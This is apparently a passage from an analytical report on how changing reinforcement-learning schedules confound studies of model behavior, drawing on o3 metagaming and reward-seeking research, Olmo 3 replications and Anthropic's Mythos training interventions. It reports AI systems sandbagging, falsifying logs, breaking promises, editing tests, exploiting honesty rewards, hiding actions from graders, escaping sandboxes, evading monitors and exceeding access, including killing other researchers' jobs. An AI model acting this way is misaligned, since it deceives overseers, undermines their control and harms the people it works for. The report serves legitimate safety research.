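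The team mixed these domains because, when it trained on one alone, the policy often learned to exploit that domain's reward and got worse at behaviors that the stage left out. Wang and colleagues, who trained on one domain at a time, report that later stages rarely damaged earlier gains. However, their preference stage lowered one model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by about 21 points, and the next stage then raised it above its earlier level.

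SK Telecom kept the training algorithm, learning rate and number of attempts constant. This rules out some of the explanations that make NVIDIA's run hard to interpret, but changing the data also changed the grading. Fixed rules check whether an answer follows instructions, while a language model judges general quality and the handling of harmful requests. Some datasets also carry a length penalty that favors shorter correct answers. If the team gave those datasets more weight, answers could generally get shorter even if no length limit changed.

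Choosing data this way is sensible if the goal is a better model, but it makes the schedule depend on the behavior an observer wants to explain. Because the objective and the behavior then affect each other, added data can look more or less effective than it was.

Suppose the developers test ten behaviors on 200 prompts each, and the true failure rate is 10% for all ten. Each measurement has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, so the highest of the ten measured rates will average about 13.3%. The developers then add data for that behavior and test it again. Even if the new data did nothing, the expected result is 10%, which looks like an improvement of more than three points.

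The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a behavior would get 2 points worse in the next stage without the added data, and the data improves it by exactly 2 points. The measured rate stays flat, so the data appears useless. Similarly, a thermostat runs the heating harder on a cold day to keep a room at the same temperature, so a record of heating and room temperature would suggest that heating has no effect.

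Comparing behaviors with one another doesn't solve the problem, because the weakest behaviors receive the most new data and may still be the worst at the end of a stage. Doctors face the same difficulty when they compare patients who received a drug with those who didn't, because sicker patients were more likely to get it.

Other schedules in this section also respond to behavior. NVIDIA reset its run when scores fell or stalled, so some recovery was likely even without the reset, although the extended version of Run 1 provides a partial check. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, each mathematics stage lasted about 100 to 200 steps, depending on how quickly the share of answers cut off by the limit reached 10%. A share of about 10% at the end of a stage would therefore provide little information about the model, while the number of steps needed to reach it would provide more.

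*Long-MDR* responded to a collapse in entropy by returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse and resuming training with a stronger incentive for varied outputs. Entropy recovered and reward began to rise again. A rollback complicates any plot against step number, because the checkpoints just before it are not ancestors of the ones that follow. A line connecting them would show a recovery that no single model went through. The collapsed branch is a useful comparison if the developers keep it and train it for as long as its replacement.

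### Matching behavior to the published schedules

To connect a behavior curve to a schedule, an outsider needs to know the step at which each part of the objective changed and have measurements of the behavior before and after each change. Meta comes closest to providing this for its Code World Model. It published the formula for the length penalty and the steps at which it changed the task mix. At step 14,125, contest programming rose from 40% to 50% of tasks and software engineering fell from 40% to 30%. At step 16,500, Meta removed mathematics problems that were too easy or too hard for the model and gave more weight to difficult software tasks.

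One of Meta's behavior measurements shows how such dates help. Over the first 4,000 steps, the share of software-engineering attempts in which the agent ran tests rose from 57% to 74%. If this measurement comes from the main run, the change in the task mix can't explain the rise, because the mix changed some 10,000 steps later. The soft length limit rose from 8K to about 30K over the same period, but it applied only to contest and mathematics tasks. The most likely cause is therefore continued training under a nearly constant software objective. The length schedule could still have affected testing indirectly, since all the tasks train the same weights.

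The dates are less helpful for explaining a change in behavior at step 14,125 itself, because Meta made other changes alongside the new objective. It added four programming languages, took away the agent's editing tools in half of the software tasks, and removed hints from the hardest ones. It also doubled the maximum batch from 8.4 to 16.8 million tokens, so each step could contain twice as much experience as before. An outsider could establish that a behavior changed when the objective did, but not which of these changes caused it.

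DeepSeek reports the exact step at which it doubled R1-Zero's length limit and plots answer length and AIME accuracy across the run, so it is simple to compare both measures before and after the change. To study other behaviors this way, an outsider would need the intermediate checkpoints or their outputs.

*Nemotron-Cascade* allows a comparison by stage. These are the results for its 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning:

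| After | Approximate steps in stage | Length limit | IFEval | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | n/a | n/a | 70.8 | 72.8 |
| Human preferences | 800 | 12K | 50.1 | 75.0 |
| Instruction following | 3,000 | 8K | 90.4 | 75.2 |
| Mathematics | 300–600 | 24K, 32K, 40K | 92.1 | 81.9 |

Instruction-following scores fell sharply in the preference stage and then rose by more in the next stage, so comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly suggest steady improvement. Both changes match what the stages rewarded. The preference stage favored answers that people like, even when they broke a precise instruction, while the next stage checked whether answers followed the instructions. Mathematics improved most in the mathematics stage, but the table doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the longer limits.

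The table also describes only one order of stages. Wang and colleagues tried training on instruction following before human preferences and got much worse results. Yet the successor model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) starts with instruction following and trains on human preferences only after two other stages. The best order evidently depends on the rest of the schedule, so a stage's effect in one pipeline may not carry over to another.

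The plots of NVIDIA's prolonged run show all eight runs, so a reader can see roughly when length or validation scores changed. But the text doesn't give step numbers for the boundaries between runs, so it is hard to tell whether a change began just before an intervention or just after. This matters most for Runs 4 to 7, where the team was reacting to the same curves that a reader would want to interpret.

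The *A.X K2 Technical Report* provides the least information. It gives the total amount of reinforcement learning, about 100,000 tasks in batches of 80, or roughly 1,250 batches if each task appeared once, but not the number of stages, their boundaries, the share of each domain or the checkpoint scores that led to each reweighting. An outsider who noticed that the model had become more cautious in the second half of training couldn't tell whether the safety data had been added by then.

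## OpenAI's o3 run: reasoning about graders across checkpoints

OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model, in 2025. Two overlapping groups of researchers have studied how checkpoints from its training reason about graders and respond to them, but neither group's report gives the schedule. By contrast, the developers of the open models published parts of their schedules but few measurements of behavior beyond benchmark scores.

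Both studies cover the part of o3's reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety or alignment training. Each found a behavior that became more common between the early and late checkpoints. Attributing the increase to more training assumes that the objective stayed much the same between those checkpoints.

### Metagaming

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a scenario. The word comes from tabletop games, where players metagame if they choose a move using knowledge from outside the game. In one example, a late checkpoint is told not to use code for a set of questions. It considers using code anyway, but does the right thing and complies because it realizes that someone inspecting the record would notice.

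Metagaming is broader than suspecting an alignment test. A model can reason about a hidden grader without deciding whether it is being trained, tested or deployed, and it can be wrong about what the grader rewards.

The share of alignment-test attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the run, although the run included no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on tests of difficult engineering work. Metagaming in the broader sense, as judged by a language model that read the reasoning, increased on both kinds of test.

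When the researchers asked checkpoints to tell test transcripts from real ones, accuracy didn't improve significantly over this period. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think this may mean that the model's tendency to bring up testing changed, rather than its ability to recognize a test.

Longer reasoning could also explain the rise, since it gives a model more chances to mention a grader. But it can't explain the rise on a test called Log Falsification, in which the model records values above a permitted limit and comes under pressure to hide them. Metagaming rose steadily on this test while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

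Another check reversed the incentive in a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In the original version, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a quiz will block its deployment. In the reversed version, scoring below the threshold blocks it. The model knows in both versions that it is being evaluated, so a growing habit of commenting on tests should have appeared in both. Reasoning of this kind increased significantly only in the original version, where the model had a reason to underperform.

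The model's actions changed less than its reasoning. In one test, it answers a private survey about its wish for power, then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. As the run went on, the model reasoned more about oversight and considered more possibilities for what might earn reward. The rate of misaligned actions was high throughout, and it fluctuated with no significant net change.

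The model's vocabulary also changed. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which researchers needed extensive manual review to find, were rare in early reasoning but later became more common and more often referred to oversight outside the scenario. Searching only for terms taken from early checkpoints would therefore understate the rise in metagaming, and searching only for terms from late ones could exaggerate it.

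### A known change of objective after the run

OpenAI gave o3 safety and alignment training after the capabilities run, so the objective certainly changed before release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compare the late capabilities checkpoint with the released model on three tests, with quite different results:

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% → 58.3% | n/a |
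| Sandbagging | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Metagaming more than doubled on one of the three tests, but an average over all three would show a moderate decline.

The score on Log Falsification may have dropped because the model learned to report honestly for good reasons, or because it stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which explanation is right. The same problem affects any comparison based on written reasoning if the objective might have changed what the model writes.

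### Contrastive synthetic-document finetuning

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, introduces a measure of reward-seeking based on a model's actions. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to detect in ordinary tests because a model that values honesty and one that tries to satisfy its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards honesty. To tell them apart, the researchers change what the model believes about the grader.

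Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test. In one example, the model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The team instead trains the belief into the model with invented documents, a method called synthetic-document finetuning. The contrastive version works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a harmless coding habit with two alternatives, such as double or single quotation marks. They also choose another authority to set against the grader, such as users or OpenAI's leadership.
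2. They describe a world in which the grader prefers double quotes and one in which the other authority prefers single quotes. A language model extracts the facts from each description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They train a copy of the checkpoint to predict the text of both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total.
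4. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses double quotes.

The documents describe only what the authorities prefer. If they also showed AI models using double quotes, the copies might just imitate those models.

A model might follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it. To rule this out, the method uses documents that put the grader in direct conflict with a second authority, the users. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar assumption. The team gave it documents about a fictional EU law that favored a certain way of writing lists. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law, and followed it.

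The result is a log-odds gap. Let $p_1$ be how often the habit appears in the copy whose documents say that the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ how often it appears in the copy whose documents say that the other authority does. The gap is the difference between the two log-odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Suppose a model uses double quotes in 80% of attempts when the grader prefers them and in 40% when the other authority does. The gap in log-odds is 1.39 − (−0.41) ≈ 1.8, and a positive gap means that the grader has more influence. A gap of zero could mean that neither authority influences the model or that both influence it equally. Log-odds are useful because a habit that already appears in 95% of attempts has little room to rise in percentage points.

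To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or the leadership. The measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please in most cases, except that the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's preference for the grader.

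### Four checkpoints and 14 tests

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in the run. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three coding habits and two directions. They then tested every copy on 14 sets of programming tasks. Two sets contained ordinary programming exercises, and the rest combined programming with a moral or alignment-related conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report. The researchers scored only the style of the code, not how the model resolved the conflict.

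Averaged over the 14 tests, the gap in favor of the grader grew during the run, whether the other authority was users, the leadership or EU law. In all three cases, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one was essentially 100%. The gaps in the three comparisons without the grader stayed flat or changed relatively little, though the estimated probability of an increase was still 98% for users against EU law.

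The rise was uneven across tests. Of the 42 combinations of a test and a grader comparison, 27 had a more than 95% probability of a rise. On the moral dilemmas, the grader's influence relative to users probably fell.

These probabilities account for the limited number of attempts per test, but not for how much the results would vary if the team repeated the document training or OpenAI repeated the whole run. The team trained only one copy per setting. In a separate check on a smaller model, five copies trained on different but heavily overlapping samples of documents ended within 4 percentage points of one another. That spread is small compared with the paper's typical gaps of 30 to 60 points, although copies trained on fully independent samples would probably have varied more.

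### Breaking a promise

Højmark and colleagues also applied the method to honesty, using only the early and late checkpoints. In the main test, the model can finish a programming task only with a certain tool, and to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, along with the log-odds gaps these rates imply:

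| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewards honesty had a larger effect, making the checkpoint keep its promise in most attempts.

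Both rates for the early checkpoint are well below its original rate. The researchers suspect the documents made honesty more prominent, whichever authority they said valued it. For this reason, the comparison between the columns is more informative than the rise from 40% to 87% between the rows. The same pattern appeared on Log Falsification, with a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late.

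### Did more training cause the rise?

An appendix to the paper considers eight other explanations for the growing gap in coding style:

| Possible explanation | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Late checkpoints mention the documents more often | Partly true, but the gap also grew among attempts that recalled the documents correctly |
| Late checkpoints reason for longer | The gap also grew among attempts of similar length |
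| Late checkpoints recall the documents more accurately | Mixed: accuracy on direct questions was about constant, but accuracy during tasks rose somewhat |
| Their original habits are closer to 0% or 100%, which inflates log-odds | Unlikely, because differences between checkpoints were modest |
| Discarding gibberish answers distorted the result | Including them made little difference |
| The rise appears only in log-odds | It also appears in percentage points |
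| Late checkpoints find the documents about graders more believable than the others | No sign of this, but the test was weak |
| Late checkpoints associate graders more closely with programming | No direct test, but the gap also grew in scenarios unlike routine programming |

The first and third explanations are the hardest to rule out. To test them, the researchers kept only attempts whose written reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for each grader comparison. But on the ten tests the team added to its original four, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's attempts met this condition, and some tests had none. The few that remain may not be typical of that checkpoint.

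All eight explanations concern whether the late checkpoints really respond more to their grader, and the evidence that they do is fairly strong. The list doesn't cover which part of the training caused the increase, and it doesn't include a changed environment mix.

Suppose OpenAI had shifted the mix during the run toward programming tasks with visible test files. The model would have had more chances to learn that it gets more reward when it finds out what the grader checks. It could then have become more sensitive to graders while its attitude to users, leadership and EU law stayed the same. All eight checks could still have given the results they did.

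Neither report indicates that OpenAI made such a change. The schedule is unknown, which is not evidence that it changed. Even with a fixed configuration, the effective mix would have drifted if OpenAI's algorithm compares attempts at the same task, as GRPO does. The checkpoints are labeled only by their order, from early to late, so an outsider couldn't match a rise between two of them to a dated change in training.

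The paper's conclusions depend on the schedule to different degrees. The conclusion that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking would hold even if a new environment had caused the increase, because training on that environment is still reinforcement learning. The conclusion that reward-seeking will probably grow as developers use more reinforcement learning depends much more on the cause. If a few environments were responsible, developers might be able to repair or remove them and train for longer without the increase.

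Højmark and colleagues argue reasonably that the amount of training matters. Working out what the grader will score highly is useful under almost any reward, so most environments should push the model in the same direction, and changes to the mix of environments should matter less. The rise was also specific to the grader, as we would expect if they are right. A general increase in the model's response to anything it reads about authorities would have shown up in the other comparisons too.

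In small experiments, the ability to recognize exploits, which Beigi and colleagues call PRIME, grew while the grader stayed the same, so a related change can occur under a constant objective. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that verbalized metagaming has also increased in more recent OpenAI runs. They also saw more reasoning about the reward process when models received further capabilities training after safety training, though they didn't investigate this in depth. An accidental feature of o3's schedule therefore probably doesn't fully explain metagaming. But the newer runs may share environments or scheduling practices with o3's, and OpenAI hasn't reported the reward-seeking measure for them. The Højmark paper acknowledges that its evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run.

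OpenAI could test this more directly by forking the run at an early checkpoint and continuing once with the original mix and once with a different one, much as Anthropic compared two continuations of its Mythos 5 model. Members of the reward-seeking team seem to consider the question open, since their list *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) includes when in training reward-seeking rises or falls the most.

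Outsiders may learn more about newer runs. In November 2026, OpenAI promised Apollo Research access to checkpoints and "training intervention records" for an assessment of its current models, according to an announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Such records could show when the objective changed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's Alexander Meinke, a coauthor of the reward-seeking paper, has since objected that OpenAI limited the assessment to part of one model's training. OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could request more.

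### Models trained to hack their tests

Results from two open models also support the method. Redwood Research had trained both with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using unit tests to supply the reward, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained version with the original, using the same documents as before. On short programming problems, the average difference in favor of the grader's preferred way of writing lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

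The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than that one trick. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had adopted reward-seeking more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did, which matches the measurements.

This shows that what a model is rewarded for can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from rewarding hacks, because the paper compares each hacking model with a version that had none of this extra training. A better comparison would be a copy trained for equally long on the same tasks, but with tests it couldn't edit. If that copy's gap grew almost as much, ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks would be the more likely cause.

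It is also unclear whether o3 changed in the same way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that successful reward hacking remained very low across o3's training environments during the period they studied. Hacks that OpenAI failed to detect could still have contributed. Otherwise, o3 must have become more sensitive to graders mostly through attempts that earned their reward legitimately, which would fit the argument that paying attention to the grader is useful almost everywhere.

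### An attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is useful for testing these explanations because its developer, the nonprofit Ai2, released the training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the model as fully traceable to its training data. In December 2026, vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* reported an attempt to replicate the o3 result on this model. The experiment applied contrastive synthetic-document finetuning to checkpoints from before and after RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as unit tests or answer keys), and the effect did not replicate. The code, documents and test outputs are public.

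The result is evidence against the idea that any amount of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes any model noticeably more reward-seeking. It is weaker evidence about o3, because the two cases differ in several ways.

OpenAI probably used far more reinforcement learning, and its environments may have given the model more reason to think about graders. Olmo 3 also had supervised training and training on preferred and rejected answers before this stage, both of which included safety-related prompts, while the o3 checkpoints came from before any safety training. A less capable model may also have a less definite idea of what a grader is, in which case the documents would have little effect.

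The method could also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the recipe doesn't suit it. vigji released adapters, which are small sets of added weights, whereas the o3 experiments retrained all of the model's weights. This difference alone is unlikely to explain a missed effect, because adapters were enough to detect the change in gpt-oss-120b and, more weakly, in Kimi K2.5.

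A related behavior did increase in the same model family. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (2026) studies Olmo 3.1, a version that Ai2 trained for about three more weeks on the same reinforcement-learning data. The paper measures how often the model wrote that it might be in a test when given 444 harmful or adversarial requests, with eight attempts at each. Across ten checkpoints, from step 50 to step 2,300, the rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

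Because the dataset stayed the same, this is better evidence than the o3 studies provide that more training can increase awareness of tests. Its effective mix could still have drifted, however. The model may also have been returning to earlier behavior, since remarks of this kind were common during supervised training and fell sharply in the preference stage just before reinforcement learning.

The rise in awareness doesn't contradict the failed replication, because a model can suspect it is being tested without aiming for what the grader rewards. Most of these remarks may also have been about users trying to trick the model. A useful next step would be to train a copy of Olmo to hack its tests, then apply the same documents to it. If the method detected reward-seeking in that copy but not in the ordinary model, the null result would be much more convincing.

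## Anthropic's Mythos Preview: a rollback and a freeze on environment changes

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has not published a full training schedule for its recent models. But it has described several changes it made while training Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a small group of customers in April 2026. Many of the details come from *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which Anthropic posted on August 31, 2026, after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests.

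### Three discarded days

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts included a reviewer, but the model also wrote these notes on tasks that had none. It was also adding more and more disclaimers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before these behaviors appeared, changed the environments to prevent the model from learning them again, and resumed training.

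Anthropic concludes that the habit of writing notes spread from the environments with a reviewer to the rest. A composition effect can't explain the notes on tasks without a reviewer, because including a reviewer in more prompts would have raised the average number of notes without producing any on the other tasks.

As with the rollback in *Long-MDR*, the step numbers don't show that a branch was discarded. Suppose Anthropic rolled the run back from step 3,000 to step 2,400. There would then be two different sets of updates numbered 2,401 to 3,000, and the final model would have received only the second. If the run finished at step 5,000, the final model received 5,000 updates, although Anthropic computed 5,600. An outsider could draw a smooth curve through the surviving checkpoints, but it would not show the discarded updates or that the environments differed before and after step 2,400.

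The curve would also mislead readers about the original environments. Anthropic discarded those three days because of how the model behaved during them, so a plot of reviewer notes might stay low across the surviving checkpoints. That would suggest that the original environments never encouraged the notes, but the discarded branch is evidence that they did.

The discarded branch and the first three days of training after the rollback also started from the same checkpoint, so they can be compared, although a difference between them could come from chance as well as from the changed environments. Training from that checkpoint several times under the old environments would show how reliably the habits returned.

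A rollback may also remove less of a habit than it seems to. In the constant-pressure model used for the LeetCode experiment, a habit takes about as long to grow from 0.001% of attempts to 0.1% as it does from 0.1% to 10%. If developers notice a habit at 10% and return to a checkpoint where it stood at 0.1%, they undo only the second half of that growth. The first half stays in the weights, and most tests would miss a habit that rare. This is why it matters that Anthropic also changed the environments.

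Anthropic later restarted another run because of a bug in a supervised dataset, according to an August 2026 Anthropic account that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The dataset contained examples of bad behavior that the model was supposed to learn to report, but because of the bug, it also learned to behave badly. When testers inserted harmful turns into a conversation, the model went along with them about twice as often as Mythos Preview had at a comparable point. Fixing the bug largely corrected this, but Anthropic still trained the model that became Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from a point before the dataset was introduced. Results from Beigi and colleagues support that caution, since correct rewards in their experiment suppressed hacking but did not remove the model's understanding of the exploits.

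### Earlier and final versions

The rollback was one of several interventions. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview "at several points" in response to reckless actions, according to the model's system card, the safety report published with it. The environments it added to penalize privilege escalation and similar behavior rewarded the model only for avoiding the behavior, not for finishing the task. Anthropic designed them this way so that the model couldn't get more reward by misbehaving less visibly. In some of these environments, the misbehavior had already happened when the model took over, and the model learned to admit what had gone wrong.

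Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a user asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it took down other researchers' jobs. Anthropic believes its training changes greatly improved the final version. This is plausible, but the final version also had more training than the earlier ones, and the amount and kind of use may have differed between versions.

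The amount of use matters most for rare behaviors. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and none in transcripts from the final version. If the true rate had stayed at one in a million, a sample of a million transcripts would contain no cover-ups 37% of the time.

Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of the run. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes (attempts at training tasks) and succeeded in about 0.01%. More broadly, it gained more access than the environment was meant to allow in about 0.2% of episodes. These averages don't show whether the rates changed during training. An average of 0.2% could mean a steady 0.2%, or 2% during one tenth of the run and zero the rest of the time. A steady rate would suggest a constant pressure,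 while a concentrated one would suggest that something happened in that tenth. Plotting the rate by step and by environment would distinguish the two.

### A month without environment changes

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools reviewed all environments before and during training, but a person had to decide what to do about each environment the tools flagged. In April, the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and required rewards and environments to follow a common specification. The teams responsible for individual environments meanwhile tested and repaired them, and each repaired environment had to pass a new review before entering another training run.

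During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Some allowed reward hacking, while others contained broken tasks or configuration errors. It returned them to the mix only after fixing them. The freeze probably affected later models more than Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had already published its assessment of the final Mythos Preview in early April.

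Freezing changes to environments doesn't keep the objective constant if developers also remove some environments. Removing those where the policy often hacks also lowers the average hacking rate immediately, because the average no longer includes them. When the repaired environments return, the average may rise again, even if the model has improved.

A group that makes up 10% of environments can also have more or less than 10% of the influence on the model. A task that the model can solve only by cheating has almost no effect while cheating rarely succeeds. If successful cheating rises from 0.1% to 5% of attempts, the share of 16-attempt groups with both successes and failures rises from 1.6% to 56%, and every success is a hack. This may partly explain why Anthropic finds that such environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behavior.

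The true share of flawed environments was probably higher than the share Anthropic flagged, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms and the automated tools missed some flaws. In an earlier test, Anthropic's training monitor reliably caught about 90% of a set of realistic hacks. One hack it missed was stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

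### Reasoning text in the reward

Around the same time, Anthropic discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Developers generally try to avoid basing rewards on this text, because a model penalized for writing down a bad plan may learn to carry out the plan without writing it down.

Suppose two attempts at an office task produce the same report, which includes an invented figure. In its reasoning for the first attempt, but not the second, the model writes that it will make the figure up. A grader that reads only the reports gives them equal scores. A grader that also reads the reasoning may score the first attempt lower, and the update then favors the second. A grader that only runs unit tests wouldn't use the reasoning even if it had access to it. The share of episodes in which graders had access to the reasoning therefore doesn't measure how strong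 the pressure on that reasoning was.

In April, Anthropic reported that the reward code could see the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. They came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. By August, Anthropic had found more sources of exposure and estimated the share of episodes that had leaked reasoning and that the model had trained on, as quoted by thezvi:

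| Model | Estimated share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

thezvi describes these figures as lower bounds. The drop from 8% to 5.1% for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that the problem turned out to be smaller, because the April figure counted all exposed episodes and the August figure seems to count only those used for training.

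Anthropic accidentally rewarded the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Whether this made the objective nonstationary depends on when the error began and ended. An error present throughout the run would be a constant flaw, though its influence would still vary with the share of office and computer-use tasks. The separate error in Opus 4.6's training was closer to a change partway through, since it affected a few episodes near the end of the run.

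Redwood Research argues that Anthropic could have caught the larger error with little effort by inspecting 100 random examples of what the graders received. That error affected 8% of episodes, so a sample of this size would have a 99.98% chance of including at least one affected episode. For the smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be at most 1%. Redwood also proposes testing directly whether the reward depends on the reasoning, by altering only the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the reward changes. Developers could run this test on every environment.

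The effect on the model is harder to establish. In April, Anthropic thought it plausible that the error had affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down. By August, according to thezvi, it believed the leak had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less reliable for monitoring, though it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents are not the main cause. The models don't sharply separate their reasoning from their answers, so ordinary training on the answers may shape the reasoning too.

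Comparing the three exposed areas with programming, before and after the exposure, could reveal an effect. If the model became less open about its plans in office work but not in programming, the leak would be a likely cause. A similar decline in both would be ambiguous, because the effect could have spread to programming.

The leak would also make it harder to track metagaming by reading a model's written reasoning, as the o3 researchers did. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, though it wrote nothing about this. In one case, it was working out how to hide actions from the grader.

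OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that graders could see the reasoning in some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood's critique had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

To find out what its quality checks might be preventing, Anthropic deliberately trained a Claude Opus-class model on 80 real environments that a model had hacked during at least one actual training run or that reviewers had found to be hackable.

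Anthropic then put the model in simulated scenarios. Some were modeled on real incidents, including one in which OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so no real systems were at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to its developer and to third parties. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, to give advice on building bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader, and to evade safety monitoring repeatedly so it could cheat on a task.

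Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. Training on a mix of flawed environments is therefore enough to produce severe misbehavior in a model that didn't show it before. As with Redwood's test-hacking models, comparing the model only with its earlier version doesn't separate the effect of the flaws from that of the additional training. The public models help because they have also had extensive reinforcement learning, but they differ in many other ways, including their alignment training, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce reward hacking.

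The misbehavior also depended on the situation. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten's discussion of Anthropic's fuller account of the experiment, the model was no worse than the regular Opus on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but it would do such things if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. A held-out evaluation of ordinary conversations could therefore give the same score before and after this training.

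The experiment can't show when hacking would begin in an ordinary run. Anthropic selected the 80 environments for their flaws, and in production such environments are mixed with many sound ones. If the sound ones discourage hacking, it could rise quickly when every environment is flawed but fall when only 10% are.

The starting model also matters. An environment qualified if any model had hacked it, but an earlier checkpoint might have lacked the skill. The same environment could therefore become harmful only later in a run. Even a precise record of when the deliberately trained model began to hack would not give the corresponding step number for Mythos Preview.

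Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its environments contributed to the summer's incidents, but it doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause. It later investigated the incidents and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 showed in one of them.

### The pause in higher-risk environments

After the incidents, Anthropic also paused, for several weeks, higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models. In a statement reported in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, the company said it needed the time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review and others for an improved monitor.

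Anthropic doesn't specify which models were in training or how far along their runs were. If a run stopped and later resumed with the same environments, the pause would have added weeks but no training steps. If the run continued without the paused environments, its task distribution changed when they were removed and again when they were restored.

The environments that resumed now included a monitor that looks for escape attempts. If a detected attempt earns nothing while an undetected one can still earn full reward, training favors escapes that the monitor misses. Anthropic modified the monitor to avoid rewarding evasion.

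## Anthropic's Mythos 5: two continuations from one checkpoint

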